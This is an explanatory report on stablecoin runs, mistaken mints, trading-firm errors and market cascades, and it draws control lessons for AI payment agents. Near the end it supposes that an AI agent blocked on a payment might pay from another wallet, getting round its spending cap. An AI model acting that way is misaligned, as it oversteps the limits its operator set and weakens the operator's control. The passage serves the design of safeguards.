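Customers of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a large US bank, withdrew more than $40 billion in one day, and regulators took the bank over on the morning of Friday, March 10, 2023. Circle had $3.3 billion there, about 8% of USDC's reserve and far above the $250,000 that deposit insurance covers. *In the Shadow of Bank Runs*, a Federal Reserve note (Du, Sonawane and Watsky, 2025), reconstructs the weekend hour by hour from blockchain and exchange records.

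Holders began redeeming USDC as soon as they heard about the takeover. Redemptions peaked shortly before Circle announced at 10 p.m. that its $3.3 billion was stuck, so some traders may have known or guessed more than the public did. Circle then redeemed almost nothing until Monday, saying that it depended on US banks' working hours. Until then, holders who wanted to get rid of their USDC had to sell it to someone else. Trading reached nearly $2 billion an hour on Saturday, and the price fell to 86 cents (88 in other price records).

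The price fell further than Circle's possible loss at SVB justified. Even if Circle had lost the whole $3.3 billion, the rest of the reserve would have been worth about 92 cents per coin. People sold at 86 cents either because they needed dollars before Monday or because they feared that more banks would fail. On Saturday Circle promised to cover any shortfall with its own money and outside capital, which supported the price but did not restore it. Holders had some reason to doubt the promise, as Circle's equity at the end of that year was only $340 million, about a tenth of its deposit at SVB.

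The episode ended after the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the federal deposit insurer announced at 6:15 p.m. on Sunday that they would protect all of SVB's depositors in full. USDC recovered sharply and returned to a dollar on Monday, when Circle resumed redemptions. Circle had redeemed $3.8 billion by Wednesday. Holders who waited lost nothing, but this does not show how USDC would have done without the guarantee. Du and colleagues think the pressure might well have continued and could have forced Circle to sell Treasury securities in a distressed market.

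In Diamond and Dybvig's model, a suspension removes the reason to run because it leaves enough assets to pay those who wait. Circle's suspension protected the reserve, since sales between holders take nothing out of it. But holders could not be sure that Circle would recover the $3.3 billion, and they could still sell to each other, so the run moved to the exchanges. Those who sold at a discount took the loss, and their buyers made a profit.

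Circle has since changed what it holds. Liberty Street Economics' *Stablecoins and (Non)Crypto Shocks* (2026) reports that by April 2023 Circle kept over 90% of its cash at the largest banks. The fund that holds most of USDC's reserve also moved into repos (short loans secured by other assets), which went from none of the fund to over 90% and now make up 69%. By late 2025, about three-quarters of these repos went through a clearing house, typically to firms such as hedge funds. The reserve is now less sensitive to interest rates but depends more on those borrowers and on the clearing house.

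### How the fall spread to other coins

The clearest example for automated payments is Dai, a stablecoin that its issuer, MakerDAO, mostly lends out against cryptocurrency worth about 150% of the loan. To hold Dai at a dollar, MakerDAO also ran a smart contract that swapped Dai and USDC one for one. The contract could not detect that USDC had fallen below a dollar, so it kept giving one Dai for each USDC. Software that exchanges use to find the best price sent USDC sellers to the contract.

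The contract's only safeguard was a limit of 950 million USDC a day, which sellers reached on Friday and again on Saturday. Dai fell along with USDC, although the rest of its collateral was still sound. Traders then bought cheap Dai and swapped it through two similar contracts for USDP and GUSD, small stablecoins with no direct exposure to SVB. They took more than half of all USDP out of its contract this way. USDP fell to 91 cents and GUSD to 96, while USDT, the largest stablecoin, rose slightly above a dollar as people moved into it.

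MakerDAO's members saw the problem on Saturday morning. They voted in just over two hours to cut the limit to 250 million and charge a 1% fee, but their rules delayed any change by 48 hours. The new settings took effect on Monday, when most of the trouble was over. The delay helps protect against someone who seizes control of the vote and tries to rewrite the contract overnight. It would have been better to delay only changes that loosen a limit and let tighter limits take effect at once.

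An AI agent could easily repeat the contract's mistake. A shop's agent instructed to treat one USDC as one dollar would have sold $100 of goods that Saturday for coins worth as little as $86, and other agents would have had a strong incentive to buy from it.

### Six redeemers or 521

Most holders could not have redeemed with Circle even on a weekday, because issuers deal only with approved customers. Some issuers make approval difficult. Ma, Zeng and Zhang (2025) report in *Stablecoin Runs and the Centralization of Arbitrage* that Circle lets businesses in general register, while Tether, which issues USDT, has a lengthy vetting process and restricts where its customers can be based. Tether's minimum redemption is $100,000, and its fee is 0.1% or $1,000, whichever is greater. The fee on a minimum redemption is 1%, so a trader who buys USDT to redeem that amount profits only if the price is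 below 99 cents.

Everyone else relies on these approved traders to keep the price near a dollar. Ma and colleagues collected every creation and redemption of six stablecoins from public blockchains. On Ethereum, 521 traders redeemed USDC in an average month, while only six redeemed USDT, and one of those six made about two-thirds of the redemptions. USDC also stayed closer to par, with an average discount of a hundredth of a cent, compared with just over half a cent for USDT. The counts are approximate because one firm can use several addresses, but the pattern fits the nineteenth-century evidence that easy redemption keeps private money at face value.

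In their model, easy redemption makes a panic more likely. Suppose holders fear that heavy redemptions will force the issuer to sell assets at a loss, leaving each remaining coin worth 97 cents. If hundreds of traders compete to buy, a nervous holder can sell at 99.5 cents, which is better than waiting. If only six traders are buying, the first wave of sales might push the price down to 95 cents, which discourages a run because the remaining holders do better to keep their coins.

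Ma and colleagues estimate that both coins face a significant risk of runs, USDT mainly because its reserve is harder to sell, and USDC mainly because a large number of traders can redeem it. These estimates come from a model fitted to data from 2021 and 2022, not from a count of actual runs. March 2023 is also a poor test of them, because the number of approved traders hardly mattered once Circle had stopped redeeming. Du and colleagues observe that this sudden halt destabilized the price and worsened the selling. As with suspensions, a restriction probably calms holders only if they know about it beforehand.

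Letting everybody redeem a stablecoin increases the risk of a run if the issuer holds assets that lose value in a quick sale. An issuer that held only cash would not face this trade-off. If an AI agent issued a coin to other agents, which could all redeem within seconds, it would need to hold almost all of its reserve in cash.

### Paxos and the extra six zeros

Paxos issues PYUSD, a PayPal-branded stablecoin with a total supply that is normally about $2.6 billion. At 3:12 p.m. New York time on October 15, 2025, it minted 300 trillion PYUSD, more than twice the value of the world's annual economic output. The Block's *Paxos mistakenly mints $300 trillion PYUSD on Ethereum, citing tech error* (2025) reports that Paxos blamed a technical error and said there had been no security breach. Paxos later minted 300 million PYUSD, presumably the intended amount.

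The amount issued was wrong by a factor of exactly one million, and each PYUSD token, like each USDC token, divides into a million units. In *Three Trillion PyUSD Minted*, whose title understates the sum, Falk thinks it highly likely that an employee entered the amount in these smaller units and the software then converted it again.

Paxos destroyed the coins about 22 minutes later. It could do so because it owned the wallet that minted them, and the coins had apparently never left its control. Aave, a lending service, froze its PYUSD markets as a precaution, and the price of PYUSD moved only briefly.

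Falk lists several checks that could have prevented the error. The contract could have capped the coins minted in one transaction or one day, or required more signatures for large amounts. The software could have warned the employee that the amount was more than all the dollars in existence. Falk also asks why the wallet could mint at all, since Paxos used it for everyday transfers. A separate wallet used only for minting would have been safer.

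### Bithumb's bitcoin prizes

Four months later, the South Korean exchange Bithumb made a similar mistake with customers' accounts. On the evening of February 6, 2026, an employee paying small cash prizes to 249 people entered the unit as bitcoin instead of won, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades*. Bithumb credited them with 620,000 bitcoin, worth about 56 trillion won, although it owned roughly 42,000 bitcoin.

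No bitcoin moved on the blockchain, because an exchange records its customers' balances in its own ledger and settles trades between them there. Some winners immediately sold to other customers. By about 7:30 p.m. the price on Bithumb had dropped from around 90 million won to 81 million, which also hurt customers who had not won prizes.

Bithumb's chief executive, Lee Jae-won, told parliament that the exchange used to require several approvals for a payout but had dropped this step during a system upgrade. It also had no separate account to limit what a promotion could pay. Financial News' *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026) reports that when a lawmaker asked whether the error could have reached 10 million bitcoin, Lee replied, "In theory, yes." Bithumb compared its ledger with its actual holdings only once a day, while its rival Upbit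 did so every five minutes. Upbit said in a statement carried by Financial News (2026) that it pays prizes only from coins it has already set aside. Under that rule, Bithumb's payout would have failed for lack of funds.

Bithumb noticed the error within 20 minutes and blocked the accounts within 35, according to Traders Union's *Bithumb announces compensation after erroneous 620,000 BTC payout*. It took back 99.7% of the bitcoin the same day, since they were only entries in its own ledger. Recipients had already sold the other 1,788 bitcoin, worth about $100 million, and Bithumb had to buy replacements with its own money. It also paid users about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in compensation (The Korea Times, 2026).

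Bithumb sued four recipients who refused to return what they owed. *빗썸, 비트코인 오지급 반환소송 3연승…남은 5억원 소송도 주목* (홍, 2026) reports that by early November Bithumb had won three of the cases, for sums between 5 million and 194 million won, while the largest, for about 500 million won, was still before the court. A lawyer quoted in the article thinks Bithumb has a strong claim because its notice stated the size of the prizes, so the winners must have known they had received too much. Bithumb also knew who the winners were, whereas someone who mistakenly pays an anonymous blockchain address would not know who received the money.

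### Citigroup's $280 payment

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Gandel and Franklin (2025) explain the error in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*. A sanctions filter had stopped four small payments to an escrow account in Brazil. The bank cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system, so the technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but didn't.

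A second official, who was supposed to check the entry before the bank processed it the next morning, also missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit appeared, and Citigroup reversed the credit several hours later. No money left the bank. Citigroup told Estrada (2025, *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*) that the error was between two of its own ledger accounts and that it could not have made a payment this large.

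The backup screen had no upper limit. Even a very high limit would have blocked $81 trillion. Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more that year, counting only cases where it got the money back. In 2020, it mistakenly sent $900 million to creditors who were in a dispute over the debt of Revlon, a cosmetics company. That money had left the bank, so Citigroup could not reverse the error just by correcting an entry.

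### Resolv's stolen key

Paxos, Bithumb and Citigroup made their errors by accident, but in March 2026 a thief deliberately minted unbacked USR coins and sold them. Resolv, the project that issued USR, backed it with ether and bitcoin and used futures contracts to offset changes in their prices. To buy USR, a customer deposited USDC, and a service run by Resolv then used a private key to approve the number of new coins. The thief broke into Resolv's cloud systems and gained use of this key.

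Sawinyh's *The Resolv USR Exploit* (2026) puts the first false mint at 2:21 a.m. UTC on Sunday, March 22. The thief deposited at most a few hundred thousand dollars and created about 80 million USR. The Block's *Resolv's USR stablecoin depegs after attacker mints 80 million unbacked tokens* (2026) reports that the thief exchanged the coins for ether worth $23.7 million. cryptonewz's *Resolv stablecoin crashes 70% as attacker extracts $25 million in ETH* (2026) reports that USR fell to 2.5 cents 17 minutes after the first mint.

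Resolv revoked the stolen credentials at 5:30 a.m., more than three hours after the first mint. It later destroyed or blocked about 46 million of the false coins, though Live Bitcoin News notes that it first had to wait out a delay built into its own contracts. It had no such power over the ether. Its recovery plan, summarised in ThreatCluster's *Panewslab Resolv Foundation Unveils Recovery Plan for USR Security Incident*, offered a dollar per coin to people who had held USR before the theft and 50 cents to those who bought it afterwards.

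Resolv had undergone as many as 18 security audits, according to the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis, quoted in The Record, but its contract accepted any amount that carried a valid signature. According to Rekt's *Resolv Labs*, there was no second signature, no check against market prices and no maximum supply.

### Caps, approvers and delays

| Case | Correct amount | Amount created | Response | Sold before the response |
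|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup, April 2024 | $280 | $81 trillion | Noticed after 90 minutes, reversed hours later | Nothing |
| Paxos, October 2025 | $300 million | $300 trillion | Destroyed after 22 minutes | Nothing, apparently |
| Bithumb, February 2026 | Small cash prizes | 620,000 bitcoin | Noticed within 20 minutes, accounts blocked within 35 | 1,788 bitcoin |
| Resolv, March 2026 | A few hundred thousand dollars at most | 80 million USR | Key withdrawn after about three hours | USR exchanged for about $24 million in ether |

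A supply cap tied to the reserve would have helped most. With this cap, the minting contract reads the value of the reserve from an outside source and rejects any transaction that would take the number of coins above it. If PYUSD had $2.9 billion in reserve and 2.6 billion coins outstanding, Paxos could mint 300 million more but not 300 trillion, regardless of who signed the transaction. The same rule would have stopped Resolv's thief. A version for exchanges, under which customers' balances can't exceed the coins in the exchange's wallets, would have stopped Bithumb from crediting coins it didn't have. The cap works equally well against a typing error, a stolen key and an AI agent with a bad plan. Because it limits the total supply, nobody can get around it by splitting one large mint into many small ones.

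The contract has to enforce the cap on minting. Many issuers offer proof of reserves, which is evidence that they own the assets they claim, often from an outside accountant or a data feed. According to Pharos' *Resolv USD*, USR had a feed that published its reserves in real time, but this did not limit minting. Publishing reserves helps people see a shortfall once the coins exist, and by then the thief may have sold them.

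A cap on minting works only if the reserve figure it relies on is accurate. If the minting agent can also write to the reserve feed, it can raise its own limit, so someone else should control the feed. Bank balances are harder to verify than tokens on a blockchain, and an accountant's monthly figure would be weeks out of date. A cap would not have helped USDC's holders in March 2023, because the problem was that Circle could not access $3.3 billion of its reserves, not that it had issued too many coins.

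Second approvers have a mixed record. One might well have caught the errors at Paxos and Bithumb, but Citigroup's missed an error of $81 trillion. The employee who caught it was looking at account balances, which suggests that a checker needs separate information, not just another look at the same screen. This matters for firms that plan to have one AI agent approve another's payments, because two copies of a model that read the same misleading field will probably make the same mistake. A second signature is more valuable against theft, provided that its key is kept somewhere else. With that arrangement, Resolv's thief would have had to break into two systems.

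A delay before anyone can spend new money gives people time to notice a mistake. One hour would have been enough at Bithumb, where all the losses came from sales in the first 35 minutes. Resolv would have needed longer, perhaps several hours, and even that would have helped only if someone was watching on a Sunday morning. Citigroup did not process its entry until the next day, but nobody found the error in that time. Delaying every new coin would annoy ordinary customers, so an issuer would probably delay only unusually large amounts.

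Inspectors from South Korea's Financial Services Commission found that three of the five main exchanges compared their ledgers with their wallets only once a day, and that the exchanges were not properly prepared to halt trading when the two disagreed. The commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) announces a comparison every five minutes, with an automatic kill switch for large mismatches. It also requires a third party to check manual payouts, and software that blocks payouts in the wrong unit or quantity. Comparing every five minutes would have been a great improvement at Bithumb, where the recipients were people. An AI agent could sell a mistaken credit within a few seconds, so exchanges that serve agents would also need to hold large credits until the next comparison.

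## Trading-firm errors: Knight Capital and Citigroup

Citigroup's $81 trillion credit stayed inside the bank, so staff could reverse it. A trading firm has less time to correct a similar mistake, because other traders accept its orders within moments and the firm must honour the deals. Regulators have published detailed findings on two such errors, at Knight Capital on August 1, 2012, and at Citigroup's London trading arm on May 2, 2022.

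### Forty-five minutes at Knight

Knight, a US brokerage, handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. One of its systems, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

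The fault was years old. The router had a function called Power Peg, which sent out small orders and counted the shares traded so that it would stop once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the software. This left Power Peg unable to stop when an order was filled, and Knight did not test for the problem.

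In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on August 1. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Staff installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

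At 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began sending Knight staff emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth received 212 customer orders with the flag and ran Power Peg, which kept sending new orders for each one. The router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. In 37 of these stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by over 10%.

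At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Their monitoring screen lagged in heavy trading, raised no alarms and did not show the account's limit. Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its technicians searched for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers started running Power Peg as well.

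By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, which it did not own and would have to buy back. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

### What a cap would have saved

Knight's $460 million loss works out to about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes, or more than $2 million for each of the 212 orders. These are only averages, because the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight closed its positions.

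The unwanted purchases and short sales came to $6.65 billion together, so Knight lost about 7 cents per dollar of position. If the positions grew at a steady rate and the loss grew in proportion, a cap on their total size would have had these effects:

| Cap on unwanted positions | Time until the router stops | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Under a second | About $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | About $7 million |
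| $1 billion | 7 minutes | About $69 million |
| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The $2 million figure was already Knight's official limit for the account where the positions built up, but no software enforced it. Losses under a low cap would probably have been smaller than the table's estimates, because a small position moves prices less. Knight was too large to do all its business under a $2 million cap, but it could have applied one to the account for unexplained trades and set a much higher cap for the whole firm.

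The cap must apply to the total of purchases and short sales. At Knight, the two differed by only $350 million, so a $500 million cap on the difference might never have stopped the router.

### $58 million in the wrong box

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK markets, describes Citigroup's error minute by minute in its *Final Notice* (2024). The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset a deal with a client. A spreadsheet tool for building these orders was not working, so the trader typed the order straight into Citigroup's order system at 8:54 a.m. The screen had one box for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader entered 58 million in the box for units. Each unit was worth almost $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

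The trader checked the total in a field that normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price, and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms, reports that 65 of the warnings were about hard limits, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were about soft limits, which a trader can override. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling. One soft limit applied to the value of the whole order, but its warning was at the bottom of the list and stated only that the value could not be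 found. A final box then showed the correct remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked by hard limits | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading algorithm | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active at cancellation | 42 | $24.6 billion |

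Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order at 9:10. That was less than 1% of what the algorithm had accepted, because the trader had chosen a setting that spread sales over the day. The setting is meant to get a better price, but it also gave Citigroup time that Knight did not have. Even so, an index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

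The trader, not Citigroup's monitoring teams, discovered the error while looking at the desk's positions for another reason, and needed several attempts to cancel the order. The team that usually monitored in-house orders was on leave. Its substitutes received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not act on them, and instead phoned colleagues and read the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the substitutes 20 minutes after the cancellation, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

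Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it almost £62 million.

### Controls that existed elsewhere in the firm

| | Knight, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks | A price limit that did not apply to the 212 orders, and no enforced cap on total positions | Limits on each stock blocked $248 billion, but none covered the whole order |
| Warnings | 97 emails, which nobody acted on | 711 in one pop-up, most of which the trader could dismiss with one click |
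| Live monitoring | Staff saw the position but not its limit or its cause | One team did not act on 284 alerts, and another raised the alarm too late |
| Authority to stop the system | No procedure for disconnecting it | The trader could cancel, and did so after 14 minutes |

Both firms already used the missing control elsewhere. Knight automatically shut down some strategies of one trading group when their losses passed a limit. Citigroup's New York desk had been subject to a hard limit on the total value of an order since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The FCA concluded that a similar limit in London would have prevented the incident, and Citigroup added one there 11 days after the error.

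A $4 billion limit is still loose for a desk that was trying to sell $58 million. It would allow a $3.9 billion order, which is 67 times too large and well above the amount that Citigroup actually sold. Citigroup had a limit better adapted to the size of the market for orders that bypassed the algorithm, blocking any that exceeded 95% of a stock's average daily trading. According to the FCA, the same rule would have stopped every order in the basket.

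Limits also weakened over time. Citigroup suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. It raised this threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it until after the error. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that traders on another desk changed a maximum order size about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval. In May 2021 a software bug disabled Citigroup's check for duplicate orders, and its systems generated more than a million orders for a single share. The exchange noticed before Citigroup did, because Citigroup's monitoring relied on alerts from the disabled check.

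### The Market Access Rule and the European kill switch

The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, already applied to Knight in August 2012. The rule requires pre-trade limits, which are automatic checks that block an order before it reaches the market. Under *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital threshold. It must also reject orders that have an abnormal price or size or look like duplicates. The broker must keep the financial limits under its "direct and exclusive control", and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

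The rule does not fix the thresholds. SEC staff guidance from 2014, summarised by Mondaq, leaves them to each firm's "reasonable business judgment".

Knight's compliance staff listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Its chief executive then signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one desk sent out live prices based on test data. It repaired that system without checking whether other systems could send bad orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

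The European Union has similar pre-trade limits and also requires a kill switch, a control that immediately stops all activity by one system or firm. (A circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone.) Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately and must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each one. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders, though the firm doesn't need a single button to do it.

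A kill switch works only if someone decides to use it, but the regulation also has requirements that don't depend on that decision. A trading system must disable itself after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. This could have stopped Power Peg within seconds. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds, and a firm can send an order that its limits have blocked only after risk managers check it and a designated person approves it.

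The kill switch requirement has applied since January 3, 2018, according to Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*, and the UK kept the regulation after leaving the EU. Citigroup's error therefore happened under rules much like those that seemed necessary after Knight's failure.

It is not clear whether errors have become rarer, because the available reviews check whether firms have controls and do not compare error numbers before and after the rules. Compliance is incomplete. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, reports in *Market Access* that examiners found firms with no pre-trade order limits, capital thresholds or checks for duplicates on some trading systems. After a sudden fall in Nordic shares in 2022, ESMA and national regulators reviewed pre-trade limits across the EU. Most firms had them, but practices were "often divergent and not always robust", according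 to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

Citigroup's order is better evidence of which controls work, because several kinds applied to it on the same morning. Hard limits and automatic suspensions held back $411 billion. The soft warnings did not stop any of it, and neither monitoring team cancelled an order.

### Trading programs and AI agents

Nobody can review 1,500 transactions a second, so an AI agent working at that speed needs a limit in place before its first transaction. Payment agents' errors may be even harder to correct than these trading errors. Citigroup's cancellation was useful because over 99% of the accepted order remained unsold, but nobody can reverse a settled x402 payment. A kill switch can therefore stop only the payments an agent has not yet made, which makes a cap on total spending more important.

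The problem of unread warnings partly applies to AI agents. An agent could read all 711 lines before continuing, which would be a real improvement on the trader. But if it can also override the warnings, they protect the operator only as far as its judgement is sound, and it may have misread the units in the first place. Alerts sent to the operator could easily go unheeded, as Knight's 97 emails did, unless the system also stops by itself until someone responds. The operator should then keep the system disconnected while looking for the fault, since Knight's attempt at a live repair spread the problem to seven more servers.

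The software at Knight and Citigroup followed fixed instructions. Power Peg, for example, repeated one step and could not look for a way around a limit. An AI agent told to complete a purchase might respond to a blocked payment by paying from another wallet. Its spending cap must therefore cover every account it can use, and the agent must not be able to change the cap. Similarly, when clients trade directly on an exchange through a firm's systems, the European regulation allows only the firm to set or change their limits.

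The law firm Macfarlanes notes in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing* that EU rules on algorithmic trading do not explicitly mention AI. ESMA still expects firms to consider AI's influence in their yearly self-assessments, and suggests that they consider retesting an algorithm after retraining a machine-learning component. An operator whose agent runs on another company's model would need to do the same whenever that company updates the model.

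Nobody was trying to deceive Knight's router or Citigroup's trader. The errors were enormous and easy to recognise once someone looked, and Citigroup's order was more than 7,000 times too large. A thief who manipulates an agent can choose normal-looking amounts and give a plausible reason for each payment. The FCA's claim that a hard limit on the whole order also reduces the risk of deliberate abuse is reasonable, but neither case tested it. A thief who knows the limit can take an amount just below it and do the same the next day.

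## Market-wide cascades and trading halts

A whole market can crash without an internal error like the ones that cost Knight and Citigroup money, when many programs each follow a rule that would be harmless on its own. Suppose ten lenders hold the same token as collateral, and each uses software that sells its borrower's tokens if the price falls to a set level: $95 for the first, $94 for the second, and so on down to $86. Each sale lowers the price by another dollar. Once the price reaches $95, the first sale takes it to $94 and triggers the second, and the tenth leaves it at $85. If the market had more buyers, so that each sale lowered the price by only 50 cents, the first sale would take it to $94.50 and no others would follow. The lenders' software is identical in both cases, so nobody could predict the outcome by inspecting it.

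### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

The best-documented cascade began when a fund company tried to protect itself against falling share prices. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, the company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The selling program was designed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, according to the US regulators' joint report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

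Pacing a sale by volume normally makes sense because a busy market can absorb more, but volume can rise without any new buyers. If traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 60,000, the program would try to sell 5,400.

High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, at first bought some of the contracts the program was selling. Other firms bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the joint report's figures for the worst seconds. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 the high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts, about half of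 all volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The index fell another 1.7%, and the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market, worth $6 billion that morning, shrank to $58 million.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where all E-mini trading takes place, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard stops trading when stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level, would trigger one another and move the price more than six index points. People and programs can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopens with an auction. CME Group, the exchange's owner, reports that the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second before the pause and rose more than 40 points after it.

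The pause did not cover individual shares, and many kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Some shares sold for a penny because dealers, who had to quote prices at all times, had left bids that low and never expected anyone to accept them. By 3:08 most prices had recovered.

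### Who or what caused it

The joint report began its account with the large sale. CME objected that the sale was only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume (response reproduced in part by the finance blog Misunderstood Finance, 2010). Comparing the sale with a full day's volume downplays it, since the program sold nearly half of its contracts in 13 minutes. In 2015, US prosecutors accused another suspect, the London trader Navinder Sarao, of placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel.

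Kirilenko and colleagues studied the fast traders' role in the crash using account-level records of every E-mini transaction over four days. From more than 15,000 accounts, they identified the 16 that traded most often while holding few contracts. On the three days before the crash, these accounts made about a third of all trades by volume. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts at once, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The relationship between their trading and price changes stayed the same during the crash, but it changed for slower market makers.

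This shows that the fast traders didn't panic, but not that they were harmless. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and prices fell considerably further. They had traded the same way earlier in the week without causing trouble. The joint report relied partly on an early version of the study, so the study is not independent confirmation of the report.

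Menkveld and Yueshen ask in another paper, *The Flash Crash*, why buyers elsewhere did not step in. The E-mini and a fund called SPY both follow the S&P 500, and arbitrage normally keeps their prices together. In *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* (INSEAD Knowledge), Yueshen writes that this link failed just before prices collapsed, and that the stocks where it failed first were the first to crash. At one point the E-mini cost over 1% less than SPY. The fund company sold most of its E-mini contracts in the minutes after the link broke, which Menkveld and Yueshen estimate cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

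They call their evidence "suggestive", and Yueshen accepts that the cause remains unknown. The two explanations fit together reasonably well, since a sale too large for the fast traders in one market is dangerous mainly when buyers in other markets cannot reach it. Under either explanation, a selling program should stop when the price moves too far or when prices that should match across two markets no longer do.

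### Ten minutes past nine on a Friday evening

Cryptocurrency exchanges operate around the clock, and their software can close a customer's position without anyone's approval. Their closest equivalent to the flash crash came on October 10, 2025, after the US government announced new tariffs on Chinese imports. The US stock market had already shut for the weekend. According to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026), exchanges forcibly closed over $19 billion of customers' positions within 24 hours, the largest one-day total on record.

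Most of these positions were perpetual futures, which are bets on a price with no expiry date. Customers typically put up only a small part of a position's value and borrow the rest of the exposure. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives an example in which a trader puts up $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position in a coin. A 10% fall would use up the whole $1,000, so the exchange's software closes, or liquidates, the position after a 9% fall. If the price has fallen 12% by the time the software finds a buyer, the position has lost $1,200 and the exchange is $200 short.

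The exchange covers such gaps from an insurance fund. When the fund runs out, the exchange takes the money from customers with winning positions by closing those positions early, a process called auto-deleveraging. Most exchanges choose whose positions to close by multiplying each trader's profit by their leverage (the size of the position relative to the money behind it).

Auto-deleveraging keeps the exchange solvent, but it can remove the hedges of careful customers. Suppose a trader owns $1 million of ether and has bet the same amount on ether falling, so gains and losses cancel out. If the exchange closes the bet, the trader is left with $1 million of ether in the middle of a crash and has a good reason to sell. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* blames the combination of high leverage and auto-deleveraging for turning the sell-off into a spiral.

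The exchange Hyperliquid publishes enough data for researchers to follow the process. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) finds a concentrated burst of closures between 21:16 and 21:21 UTC, with one wave closing $387 million of positions, mainly in the largest coins. Chitra counts $2.1 billion closed in 12 minutes, in more than 40 separate rounds. He calculates that Hyperliquid took $45 million to $52 million more from winning traders than it needed to cover the shortfall. He also proves that no auto-deleveraging rule can fully protect the exchange's solvency, its future revenue and fairness to traders at the same time. Better rules can still reduce the damage, but they must be in place beforehand because the rounds are only seconds apart.

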